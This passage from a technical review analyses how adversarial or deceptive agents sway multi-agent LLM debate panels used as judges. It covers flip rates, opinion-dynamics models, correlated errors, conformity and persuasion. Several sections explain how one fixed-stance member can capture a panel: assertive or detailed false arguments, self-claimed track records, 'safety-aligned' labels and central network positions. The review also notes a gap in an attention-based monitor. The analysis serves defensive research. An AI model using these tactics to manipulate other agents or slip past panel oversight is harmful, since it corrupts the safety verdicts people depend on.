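The 96% for GPT-4.1 doesn't mean much because it depends on a penalty of only 0.3 points. The 34% is more worrying because small models are cheap, which makes them attractive for panels with many members.

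Even the accuracy-based thresholds may be too generous. The formula gives a new error the same weight as a new correction, as Nilayam and colleagues point out about their own thresholds. An operator who considers losing a correct answer worse than missing a correction should use a lower threshold. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a Llama copy in the same seat would be honest. The attacker in these experiments works through a member's instructions, and a Llama copy can receive hostile instructions as easily as an outside model.

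### When an adversary is already on the panel

Nilayam and colleagues also tested that case. They turned one of three identical members into an adversary, then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. They measured the damage with the flip rate, which is the share of questions that at least one honest member gets wrong at the end, out of those that all honest members first answered correctly. If there are 50 such questions and an honest member ends up wrong on 10 of them, the flip rate is 20%.

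| Honest members and questions | Three honest copies | One copy adversarial | One copy adversarial, one replaced by honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench (science problems) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

For Llama, the adversary more than doubled the flip rate, even though the harmful-revision rate fell slightly, from 89.1% to 87.2%. The replacement then brought the flip rate below that of the panel without an adversary.

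Part of this improvement may come from counting a steadier agent in place of a less steady one, rather than from protection, because the flip rate in the last column covers both the remaining Llama copy and gpt-oss-120b itself. The two honest Llama copies had a combined flip rate of 30.8%, so each must have flipped on at least 15.4% of the questions on average. If gpt-oss-120b never flipped and the remaining Llama behaved as before, the rate would still be at least 15.4%. The actual rate is 6.1%, so the remaining Llama probably did become steadier, although the set of questions also changes slightly because gpt-oss-120b must have answered them correctly too.

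The same reasoning gives less support for a protective effect with GPT-4.1. On MATH-hard, the swap alone could lower the rate to about 4.6%. The actual rate was 5.4%, so the drop can be explained without assuming that gpt-oss-120b protected the other agents. On SciBench, the swap alone could lower the rate to about 3.7%, but the actual rate was 2.6%, which suggests a small protective effect.

On MATH-hard, the GPT-4.1 adversary made some honest members' final answers wrong and others' right. The researchers compared the same members' final answers with and without the adversary. In 78 cases a member was right without it and wrong with it, and in another 78 the reverse was true. Some members settled on the adversary's wrong answer, while others kept a correct answer that they would have abandoned in an honest debate.

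The quality of the adversary's argument made no consistent difference in this setting. The researchers tested four versions, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and found flip rates of 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%. They conclude that having a committed wrong member matters more than how well it argues. But they ran this test with GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard, where the flip rate is 8.7% even without an adversary, so there was hardly any effect for better arguments to strengthen. Amayuelas and colleagues did find a difference on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 panels lost 32.4 points of accuracy over the debate when the adversary could choose the most persuasive of several arguments, compared with 25.6 when it could not. The results may also differ because mathematical errors are easier to check than claims about misconceptions.

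These adversaries are fairly simple. Nilayam and colleagues tested neither a member trained to persuade, like the one in *Persuasion from Within* (2026), nor several colluding members, which Liu and colleagues include in *MADBench*.

### Mixing different models as a defence

When gpt-oss-120b replaced one Llama copy on a panel that included an adversary, the honest members' accuracy after one revision rose from 40.6% to 76.3%. This is good evidence for putting different models on a panel, but gpt-oss-120b was also much better at these problems than Llama. Llama may have benefited from a stronger panel member of any model family. Adding a different honest model of equal ability would test diversity better, but the study doesn't include that test for Llama.

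Other evidence favours mixing models. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) tested systems in which a manager model coordinates groups of agents, some of them malicious, and found that using more underlying models improved security. Among the panels that judged AdvBench requests, one with six different models let through far fewer harmful requests than one made up mostly of Llama 3 copies.

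However, a panel needs members that make different mistakes, and choosing models with different names or developers doesn't guarantee that. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder for an operator to build a panel that is both strong and diverse.

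*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checking model from another family did not share fewer errors with the model it complemented. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Gains were largest where the errors overlapped least, though the comparison covers only six set-ups. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that using different families did not, by itself, consistently make language model judges more diverse. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point gave less diversity than using a different model, with error correlations of 0.36–0.39 between the two versions and an average of 0.24 between different models. An operator would do better to measure how often candidate models get the same questions wrong than to choose by family.

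A mixed panel can be less accurate even when every member is honest. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates with teams of ten small models, split evenly between two model families. In three of four comparisons, the mixed team was less accurate than a team made up entirely of its better model. On difficult arithmetic, the mixed Qwen and Llama team scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for the all-Qwen team and 39.3% for the all-Llama team. The exception was a team of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0% on the same task, well above either model's own team. These are single runs on 100 questions, so the exact gaps aren't reliable, but they show that a weaker honest member can make a stronger one less accurate.

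Giving members different information is riskier than giving them different models. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a layered system in which six agents, drawn from several models, pass their arguments to a seventh that answers. The agents don't reply to one another, so this is a pipeline rather than a debate. In the most severe case, the researchers split a reading text between the agents and showed none of it to the final model, which therefore couldn't check a false claim against the source. One deceptive agent cut accuracy on the reading questions from 92.8% to 44.3%. Larger final models resisted better in other tests, but they still lost accuracy.

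Finally, it may matter whether members know which model wrote a message. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a group's unanimous wrong answer and measured how often they gave up their own answer to follow it. They did so 13.3% of the time when the group had no label and 16.7% when its label matched their own, such as the same model family or an arbitrary team colour. Adding one member with the correct answer and a different label raised the rate to 21.4%. If most members of a panel are copies of one model and already agree on a wrong answer, adding a different model that gives the correct answer could therefore make the others more likely to follow the majority. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed an unlabelled group only 6.7% of the time, and most of the labels' effects disappeared. The problem is therefore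 likely to be greater on panels that exchange verdicts without reasoning, and an operator can reduce it by leaving model names out of the messages.

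## The arithmetic of one unchanging vote in a group

A member with a fixed stance always contributes one vote for it and may also change the votes of others. Simple models can separate these two effects and show how much influence a member gains just by holding its position while everyone else adjusts.

### Counting votes

Suppose three reviewers each judge a request correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

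0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

If one reviewer always votes for the wrong verdict, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 0.9² = 81% of the time. The panel is then less accurate than one honest reviewer working alone. The same is true for any reviewer accuracy p between 0 and 1, because p² is smaller than p in that range.

The calculation so far assumes that no reviewer persuades another. Suppose instead that each honest reviewer who was right gives in during the discussion 10% of the time, independently, and that those who were wrong stay wrong. Each is then right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both are right 0.81² = 65.6% of the time. The fixed vote alone lowered the panel's accuracy by 16.2 points, and this modest amount of persuasion lowers it by another 15.4.

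In a panel of five with one member fixed, three of the four honest reviewers must be right. Without persuasion, the chance of that is 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 94.8%. The same method gives the other figures:

| Panel size | All honest | One fixed on the wrong verdict | One fixed, and right reviewers give in 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 81.0% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.4% |
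| 7 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 91.3% |

Five reviewers can easily outvote one bad member, but a little persuasion is enough to cancel that advantage. If reviewers who are right give in 5% of the time, the panel of five is right 89.7% of the time, slightly less often than a single reviewer. The table assumes that persuasion is equally likely in panels of every size, but it may well be rarer in large ones, as the results for growing panels of Llama 3 suggest.

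### Repeated averaging

The voting model treats a change of mind as a single event. A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 follows opinions as they shift from round to round. Each agent has a number between 0 and 1, such as its degree of belief that a request is safe. In every round it replaces this number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

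Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Let two listeners start at 0 while a third agent stays at 1 throughout. Each listener gives the fixed agent a weight of 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 equally between itself and the other listener. The listeners start at the same point and follow the same rule, so they always have the same belief, x(t):

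x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − x(t+1) = 0.8(1 − x(t)). The gap between the listeners and the fixed agent starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth each round, so x(t) = 1 − 0.8ᵗ. The listeners' belief is 0.2 after one round, then 0.36, 0.488 and 0.590. It passes one half in round 4, and from then on all three agents would vote for the fixed agent's verdict.

This effect depends on the third agent never updating. If it still started at 1 but averaged with the same weights as the listeners, all three would be at 0.2 after one round and stay there. When it never updates, the same weight of 0.2 eventually moves the listeners five times as far, to 1.

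*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) applies a general version of this result to networks of language models. In the averaging model, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it around to that opinion, however little weight they give it. A smaller weight delays this. With a weight of 0.1 the listeners pass one half in round 7, and with 0.01 in round 69. The delay can protect a panel, because many debates stop after two or three rounds. In the example above, a debate with two revisions would end with the listeners at 0.36, still on the correct side of one half.

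### Holding on to a first opinion

The averaging listeners forget where they started. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a version in which each agent stays partly attached to its first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) xᵢ(0)

The number s is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with s = 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and an agent with s = 0 never changes its stance.

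The two listeners' first opinion is 0, so the last term disappears and their rule becomes x(t+1) = s(0.8x(t) + 0.2). They stop moving at the value x* that the rule leaves unchanged:

x* = s(0.8x* + 0.2), so x* = 0.2s / (1 − 0.8s)

Each round multiplies the listeners' distance from x* by 0.8s, so they converge to x*. They settle below one half if 0.4s < 1 − 0.8s, which means s < 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Listeners with s = 0.5 settle at 0.17, those with s = 0.8 at 0.44 and those with s = 0.9 at 0.64.

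The denominator can also be written as 0.2s + (1 − s). The first term is the pull of the fixed agent, and the second is the pull of the listener's own first opinion. Their relative size determines where the listener settles. The other listener drops out of the formula because it is in the same position. If the fixed agent's weight is w instead of 0.2, the threshold is s = 1/(1 + w).

This threshold applies to a panel that counts votes. Abedini and colleagues instead consider the attacker to have taken over once it determines more than half of the group's average opinion, with its own opinion included in the average. In the example, the average reaches one half when the listeners are at 0.25, which happens at s = 0.625. A panel that averages its members' stated confidence is therefore easier to capture than one that takes a majority vote.

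Adding members helps only if it reduces the share of attention the attacker gets. Abedini and colleagues show that the attacker's influence on the average disappears in a very large, fully connected group if every member divides its attention equally. If the attacker keeps a weight of 0.2, perhaps because its messages are more assertive, the listeners settle at the same x* however many there are.

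Attachment to first opinions can keep a group from ever agreeing, even when everyone is honest. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives conditions under which each agent's opinion in this model settles at a weighted average of the group's first opinions. These averages usually differ from agent to agent.

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, found a similar tension in groups of language models playing a game. The members had to agree on one of two colours to earn anything, but half earned slightly more from one colour and half from the other. Groups of 36 open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, while groups of ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180. The researchers attribute the difference partly to ChatGPT being quicker to give up its preferred colour when most of its neighbours showed the other one. The two sets of games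 covered different conditions, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

### Why debate doesn't help on average

Neither model so far distinguishes better arguments from worse ones, and the model in *Debate or Vote*, by Choi and colleagues, doesn't either. But *Debate or Vote* examines a different question, whether reading other agents' answers makes an agent more likely to be right.

In this model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. (Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.) When the agent reads a set of answers, which includes its own, it adds one to the matching count for each. Let A be the total of its counts and p its belief in the right answer, so that the count for the right answer is pA. Suppose it reads n answers from agents whose beliefs in the right answer average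 p as well. It can expect np of those answers to be right, so:

expected new belief = (pA + np) / (A + n) = p

The expected belief after the exchange is the same as before it, which makes the process a martingale. Any one debate can still go well or badly, because an early run of right answers makes further right answers more likely, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. Under these assumptions, discussion alone doesn't raise expected correctness, so any improvement over a single agent must come from the vote.

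An agent's expected belief stays the same from round to round only if the agents it reads have, on average, the same belief as it does. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. An agent that always gives the same answer breaks it. Suppose two honest agents each have counts of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so p = 0.7. If a third agent is like them, they can expect 2.1 right answers out of three, and their expected belief stays at (7 + 2.1)/13 = 0.7. If the third agent always gives the wrong answer, they can expect only 1.4, and their expected belief drops to (7 + 1.4)/13, or about 0.65. It falls below one half after seven rounds, though the decline slows because each new answer changes their belief less as the counts grow.

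Choi and colleagues also have a version for agents that differ from one another, in which the group's pooled belief stays the same on average. It requires every agent to have the same total count and to keep adding what it reads to its counts. A fixed member meets neither condition, since no finite set of counts would make it repeat one answer forever.

If the fixed member is right, the group drifts toward the correct answer instead. In one experiment, every agent that had given a correct answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This can't be done in practice, because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much a committed member can help a panel.

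The measurements partly support the theorem. With the same model, a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9% on the benchmarks, while a two-round debate averaged 73.8%. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of individual agents barely changed on some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. But it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic questions, although the theorem predicts no change on average. This suggests that debate can make honest, identical agents less accurate.

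### How many independent votes a panel has

The voting figures assumed independent mistakes, and members that run similar models seldom make those. A standard formula converts a panel of n members into an equivalent number of independent votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it from the variance of the average vote. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every pair of votes has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then:

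p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent votes it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. It approaches 1/r as n grows, so a thousand members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. On safety data, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of 0.60 among GPT-5.6-sol,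 Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three equivalent to 1.37 independent votes. These judges voted without talking to each other, and discussion can reduce their independence further.

The formula for the effective number of votes does not suit a panel with a fixed member. If every test request is harmful, a member that always votes "safe" is always wrong, so its errors never vary and their correlation with any other member's errors is undefined. An operator who entered that correlation as zero would count the panel's worst member as a fully independent vote. The paper on judge agreement warns more generally that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

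Correlated errors can reduce the damage from a fixed member. In the panel of three, both honest reviewers must be right, which happens with probability p² + rp(1 − p). If each is 90% accurate, this probability rises from 81% when their mistakes are independent to 90% when they always err together. The same change lowers the all-honest panel's accuracy from 97.2% to 90%. A panel of near-identical members therefore loses less accuracy to a saboteur, mainly because it gained less from having several members.

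### How well the models fit groups of language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model on groups of four to eight agents answering multiple-choice questions, with one agent told to defend a wrong answer. Across six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs over ten rounds. Equations fitted only to the debate up to round 7 still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. This was a fairly easy test because beliefs had usually settled before round 10.

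The model also predicts how the attacker's possible positions rank by their effect. An attacker at the center of a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through it, turned honest agents from right to wrong answers at a rate of 0.65. The rate was 0.33 when every agent could read every other agent and 0.24 when the attacker was at the edge of the star.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the susceptibility s directly. Five copies of a model discussed an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds, each starting from a different attitude. The average s ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. These values would leave the listeners at 0.48 and 0.90 under the formula above, and all five models tested except GPT-4o mini would be over the threshold. The estimates are probably high for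 a safety panel, because nothing about Noah was true or false and the prompt told the agents to combine the others' messages with their own views. The equations also fitted Mistral Large worst.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The groups approached agreement about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts, but on a different opinion. DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to end up against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members had started on the other side.

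*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) added a separate term for such a built-in opinion to the equations. In groups of 30 discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, this reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agent of it. The built-in opinion had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, and the agent's neighbours together had at most 0.17.

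If listeners give weight w to the fixed agent's verdict of 1 and weight β to a built-in opinion b, they settle at (w + βb)/(w + β). With b = 0, they end up closer to the fixed agent's verdict only if w > β. The built-in opinion acts like a second fixed agent, which may favour either verdict. A model trained to recognise a request as harmful should be hard to move on that request, but on an ambiguous one its built-in opinion may be weak or may already favour the attacker's verdict.

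All these equations treat a message as a number with a weight, whereas a language model responds to its content. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how far eight small models moved towards another agent's stated belief in 73,080 exchanges. In an averaging model, an agent can only move part of the way towards the other's belief, but in 5% to 24% of the exchanges with a clear disagreement, depending on the language model, the agent moved away from it. In simulated populations of Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the agents' wording from hedged to assertive lowered the average final belief from 0.61 to 0.30. A message may also misstate the belief behind it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions when putting them into words, while a Claude model mainly exaggerated negative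 ones.

Dhayalkar's simulations also contradict the prediction that a fixed agent brings the whole group to its view. In populations of 10,000, holding up to 10% of the agents at 95% belief in a claim moved the final average by at most 0.15. Under DeGroot's rule, with half the weight on the other agent's belief, an average starting at 0.5 would have moved by about 0.36 in the same 30 rounds. The committed agents mostly prevented agreement, and with Llama-3.1-8B the share of simulations that ended in consensus fell from 100% to zero.

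The conflict with Abedini and colleagues' findings may stem from what the fixed agents were able to do. Dhayalkar's simulations rest on exchanges in which an agent stated a percentage in a set phrase, while the attackers in the smaller groups gave reasons and rebutted objections for ten rounds. A debate is closer to the second case. An operator can't rely on the averaging models to predict the exact point at which a panel gives way, because the weight w depends on the argument and on who makes it.

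## How reading other agents changes an agent's answer

The averaging models give each agent a fixed weight in its readers' answers. *Who Convinced Whom*, by Arnesh Batra and colleagues, measures what that influence depends on in panels where every agent is honest. An agent with a fixed stance influences its readers through the same tendencies they show in honest panels.

Researchers say an agent conforms when it changes its answer to match its peers'. Sycophancy is a narrower term, which *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. An agent may also switch because a peer has found a real mistake, and you can't tell from the answers alone why it switched.

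### A control without peers

Batra and colleagues built MAD BENCH, which is unrelated to *MADBench* by Yuwan Liu and colleagues. The benchmark has 2,400 questions, split equally among three categories: knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as policy disputes, do not, so they can only be used to measure whether an agent changed its mind.

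Each panel had three copies of one open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). The agents answered alone and then revised three times, or twelve times on a subset of 600 questions. In the control, called reflection, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds but saw only their own previous answers.

The control is necessary because agents often change their answers when they are simply asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents difficult multiple-choice questions and examined those on which the agents disagreed. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Without the first figure, a researcher might attribute all of the 50.6% to the peers, when they added about 14 points. The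 rate of change without peers also depends on the model. On the same benchmark, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

### Answers that change before any reasoning

The first experiment tested whether an agent's answer changes while it reads the other agents' responses or while it writes its own reasoning. Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and made the agent choose an option immediately. They then checked whether this choice matched the new answer in the original response.

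| Model | Match after reading peers | Match in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Among agents that kept their answers, the immediate choice matched the kept answer 97–99% of the time in both conditions, so stopping an agent early doesn't by itself make its answer unreliable.

In debate, about half to two thirds of the changes in answer were already in place before the agent wrote anything, and the rest emerged as it wrote. For the early changes, the reasons the agent gave may only justify a choice it had already made, so the transcript may not show why it gave way.

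Two checks with Qwen tested whether any text in place of the missing reasoning would have the same effect. With neutral filler of the same length, the gap between debate and reflection was 47 points, close to the original 43. Reasoning Qwen had written for a different question on a similar topic cut the gap to 4.6 points.

Most of the change in the second result was in the reflection control, so the result is not good evidence that unrelated reasoning cancels the peers' influence. The match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0% in reflection and fell from 65.4% to 52.6% in debate. A likely explanation is that an agent with nothing new to read tends to repeat its old answer, and unrelated reasoning makes it more likely to change that answer. Many of the questions have only two options, so an agent that drops its old answer on one of them automatically matches the new one.

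### What in a message persuades

To compare parts of a message, the researchers measured how far each part moved an agent from its own answer X towards a peer's answer Y. Their measure is the adoption margin:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7. For Qwen, the results compared with seeing no peers were:

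| What the agent saw | Increase in m | Odds of the peer's answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning without the final answer line | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Final answer line only | 0.59 | 1.8 |

By this measure, reasoning accounts for 69% of the two separate effects combined (1.31 out of 1.90). The share is 60% for Gemma, and between 66% and 70% for all three models on questions about values. These shares probably overstate the role of reasoning, because an argument usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line.

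Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found that brief reasons had a much smaller effect. They told 23 open models that four peers all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers when the peers gave no reason, 24.9% when the peers added one line of reasoning, and 18.6% when the peers claimed to be certain.

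Longer arguments about the specific question are more persuasive. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues with a single peer, a plausible false argument raised GPT-4o's adoption of a wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 20.0% to 37.2%. These rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give way. Still, an agent with a fixed stance probably persuades others more by arguing in detail than by insisting that it is right. However, Nilayam and colleagues found no consistent advantage for better arguments with GPT-4.1.

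### Who the message appears to come from

Batra and colleagues also varied whether they described a peer as a professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in description shifted the adoption margin.

| Change of description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor, record unknown | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
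| Poor record to strong record, ordinary person | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than credentials for every model, although credentials also had a considerable effect on Gemma. When the researchers altered the models' internal states directly, making the track-record and credentials changes equal in size, track record had 3.7 times the effect of credentials in Qwen, 14.3 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma.

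These track records were only claims in the prompt, although it is sensible to trust a source with a good record. A compromised agent that writes its own introduction could also claim a good record, so the system should supply track records from its own measurements. Safety labels carry a similar risk. When Soffer and colleagues labelled a unanimous wrong group "safety-aligned", models followed it 19.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for an unlabelled group and 6.2% for one labelled as not safety-aligned.

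Status may matter more when one agent makes a request of another. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) found that agents in lower-status roles complied with unsafe requests more often than those in higher-status roles.

The agents also favoured text labelled as their own. In another test, Batra and colleagues swapped an agent's previous response with a peer's, so that each appeared under the other's label. Labelling a response as the agent's own raised the margin in its favour by 0.75 for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma, enough to roughly double the odds for Qwen and almost quadruple them for Gemma. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by at most about 0.03. This preference gives honest members some protection against persuasion, as long as the orchestrator labels the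 messages correctly.

Language models draw on earlier parts of a text through a mechanism called attention. In a final experiment on individual agents, blocking attention to the peers' messages removed all of their measured influence in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in a different way, which blocking attention can't interrupt. A monitor that tracks only attention would therefore miss about a fifth of the influence in Qwen.

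### More agreement, little more accuracy

The researchers measured the exchange's effect on the whole panel by comparing the final majority with a vote on the agents' three first answers. They also counted how often all three agents agreed on a wrong answer.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, debate against first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in unanimous wrong answers, debate against reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
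| 2–1 splits that became unanimous and kept the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Llama's accuracy gain is too small to distinguish from zero. All comparisons of accuracy and unanimous errors leave out questions with unreadable answers. Including them would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and counted against the vote.

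Even a one-point gain overstates the benefit of debate. The paper describes the vote as using equal computing power, but the vote uses only the three first answers, while the debate produces nine more. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compared debate with a vote that used as many tokens and found debate 1.5 points less accurate on difficult multiple-choice questions. Hao and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, debate and reflection each raised the majority's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%, but debate used 57% more tokens. In the MAD BENCH experiments, debate clearly beat reflection only with Llama, which became less accurate when it reconsidered alone.

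Unanimous errors increased in debate because panels that started with a 2–1 split became unanimous at least twice as often as in reflection, usually on the answer that already had two supporters. When the first majority was wrong, 76% of panels for both Qwen and Llama ended up unanimous on that wrong answer in debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in reflection.

A lone member with the right answer therefore usually loses the debate, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. This helps an attacker who controls one member of a panel of three. If one of the two honest members starts out with the attacker's answer, the other is outnumbered, and ordinary debate will often lead it to switch to that answer too.

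### From three agents to about one

Across all questions with a reference answer, the formula for effective votes gives the three agents 1.07 independent votes after three rounds of debate for every model, and between 1.27 and 1.62 after reflection. The copies therefore shared many errors even without talking to each other, and debate removed most of their remaining independence.

The contrast between debate and reflection is larger on questions where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, the panels were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 votes with debate and 1.70 to 2.10 with reflection. Part of that difference comes from the choice of questions, since agents who disagree can't all be right at the start.

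An operator therefore shouldn't treat three matching answers after a debate as three separate pieces of evidence, even if the panel is usually right.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of up to 30 agents and found that the loss of variety in their answers depends on the task. When 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B reconsidered difficult arithmetic problems alone, their answers were as varied as those of about six independent agents. After debate, that number fell to 1.8. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the copies were equivalent to little more than one independent agent even before they exchanged messages. Using three model families raised the estimated limit for debating teams on those questions from about 1.2 to 1.9. These figures measure how varied the answers are, not how independent the errors are.

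### Results on safety and refusal

The safety questions in MAD BENCH cover five kinds of case:

- 180 plainly harmful requests, a quarter of them from AdvBench.
- 180 scenarios that invite a model to deceive.
- 130 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "crack open" a beer.
- 130 unsafe requests that contrast with these harmless ones.
- 180 borderline requests with no reference answer.

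In most of these cases, agents choose between options such as "comply" and "refuse" and don't write the reply itself.

Peers had less influence on safety questions. A whole message raised Qwen's adoption margin by 1.23, compared with 1.97 on values and 2.86 on knowledge. This multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the agent's own by about 3 on safety, 7 on values and 17 on knowledge. The share due to reasoning was much the same, at 72%.

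Results for whole panels varied more between models. The table below shows accuracy at the first vote and at the end of the debate, and compares unanimous wrong answers in reflection and in debate.

| Questions | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy | Qwen unanimous wrong | Llama unanimous wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 87.9% to 89.4% | 73.9% to 78.1% | 6.9% to 10.1% | 16.0% to 19.8% |
| Knowledge | 87.8% to 88.9% | 75.7% to 71.6% | 6.7% to 9.5% | 11.0% to 22.9% |
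| Values | 88.9% to 89.6% | 85.5% to 86.0% | 6.1% to 9.7% | 5.4% to 12.8% |

Debate worked best for Llama on safety, where its accuracy rose by 4.2 points; on knowledge, its accuracy fell by 4.1. Llama's unanimous errors still increased on safety, but by less than in the other two areas. For Qwen, safety hardly differed from the other areas.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of safety question. With Qwen, debate barely increased agreement on plainly harmful requests, because the agents already agreed. That initial agreement offers little protection if an attacker can create a disagreement, as Fengyuan Liu and colleagues did on requests from AdvBench. Debate's tendency to lock in a wrong first majority was strongest on the deception scenarios, at 31 points. Seeing only a peer's answer did not sway agents on those questions, so the peers' arguments probably caused the effect.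 In the same breakdown, nearly all of Qwen's accuracy gain came from advanced academic questions and none from safety questions, which conflicts with the 1.5-point gain in the table. The two analyses may use different subsets of questions.

### Larger models and one wrong peer

The three models in these experiments are small, but larger ones conform too. Hussain and Nielbo tested models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found no relationship between a model's number of active parameters, those it uses for each token, and how readily it followed a wrong group. But on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, models with higher accuracy gave up fewer correct answers.

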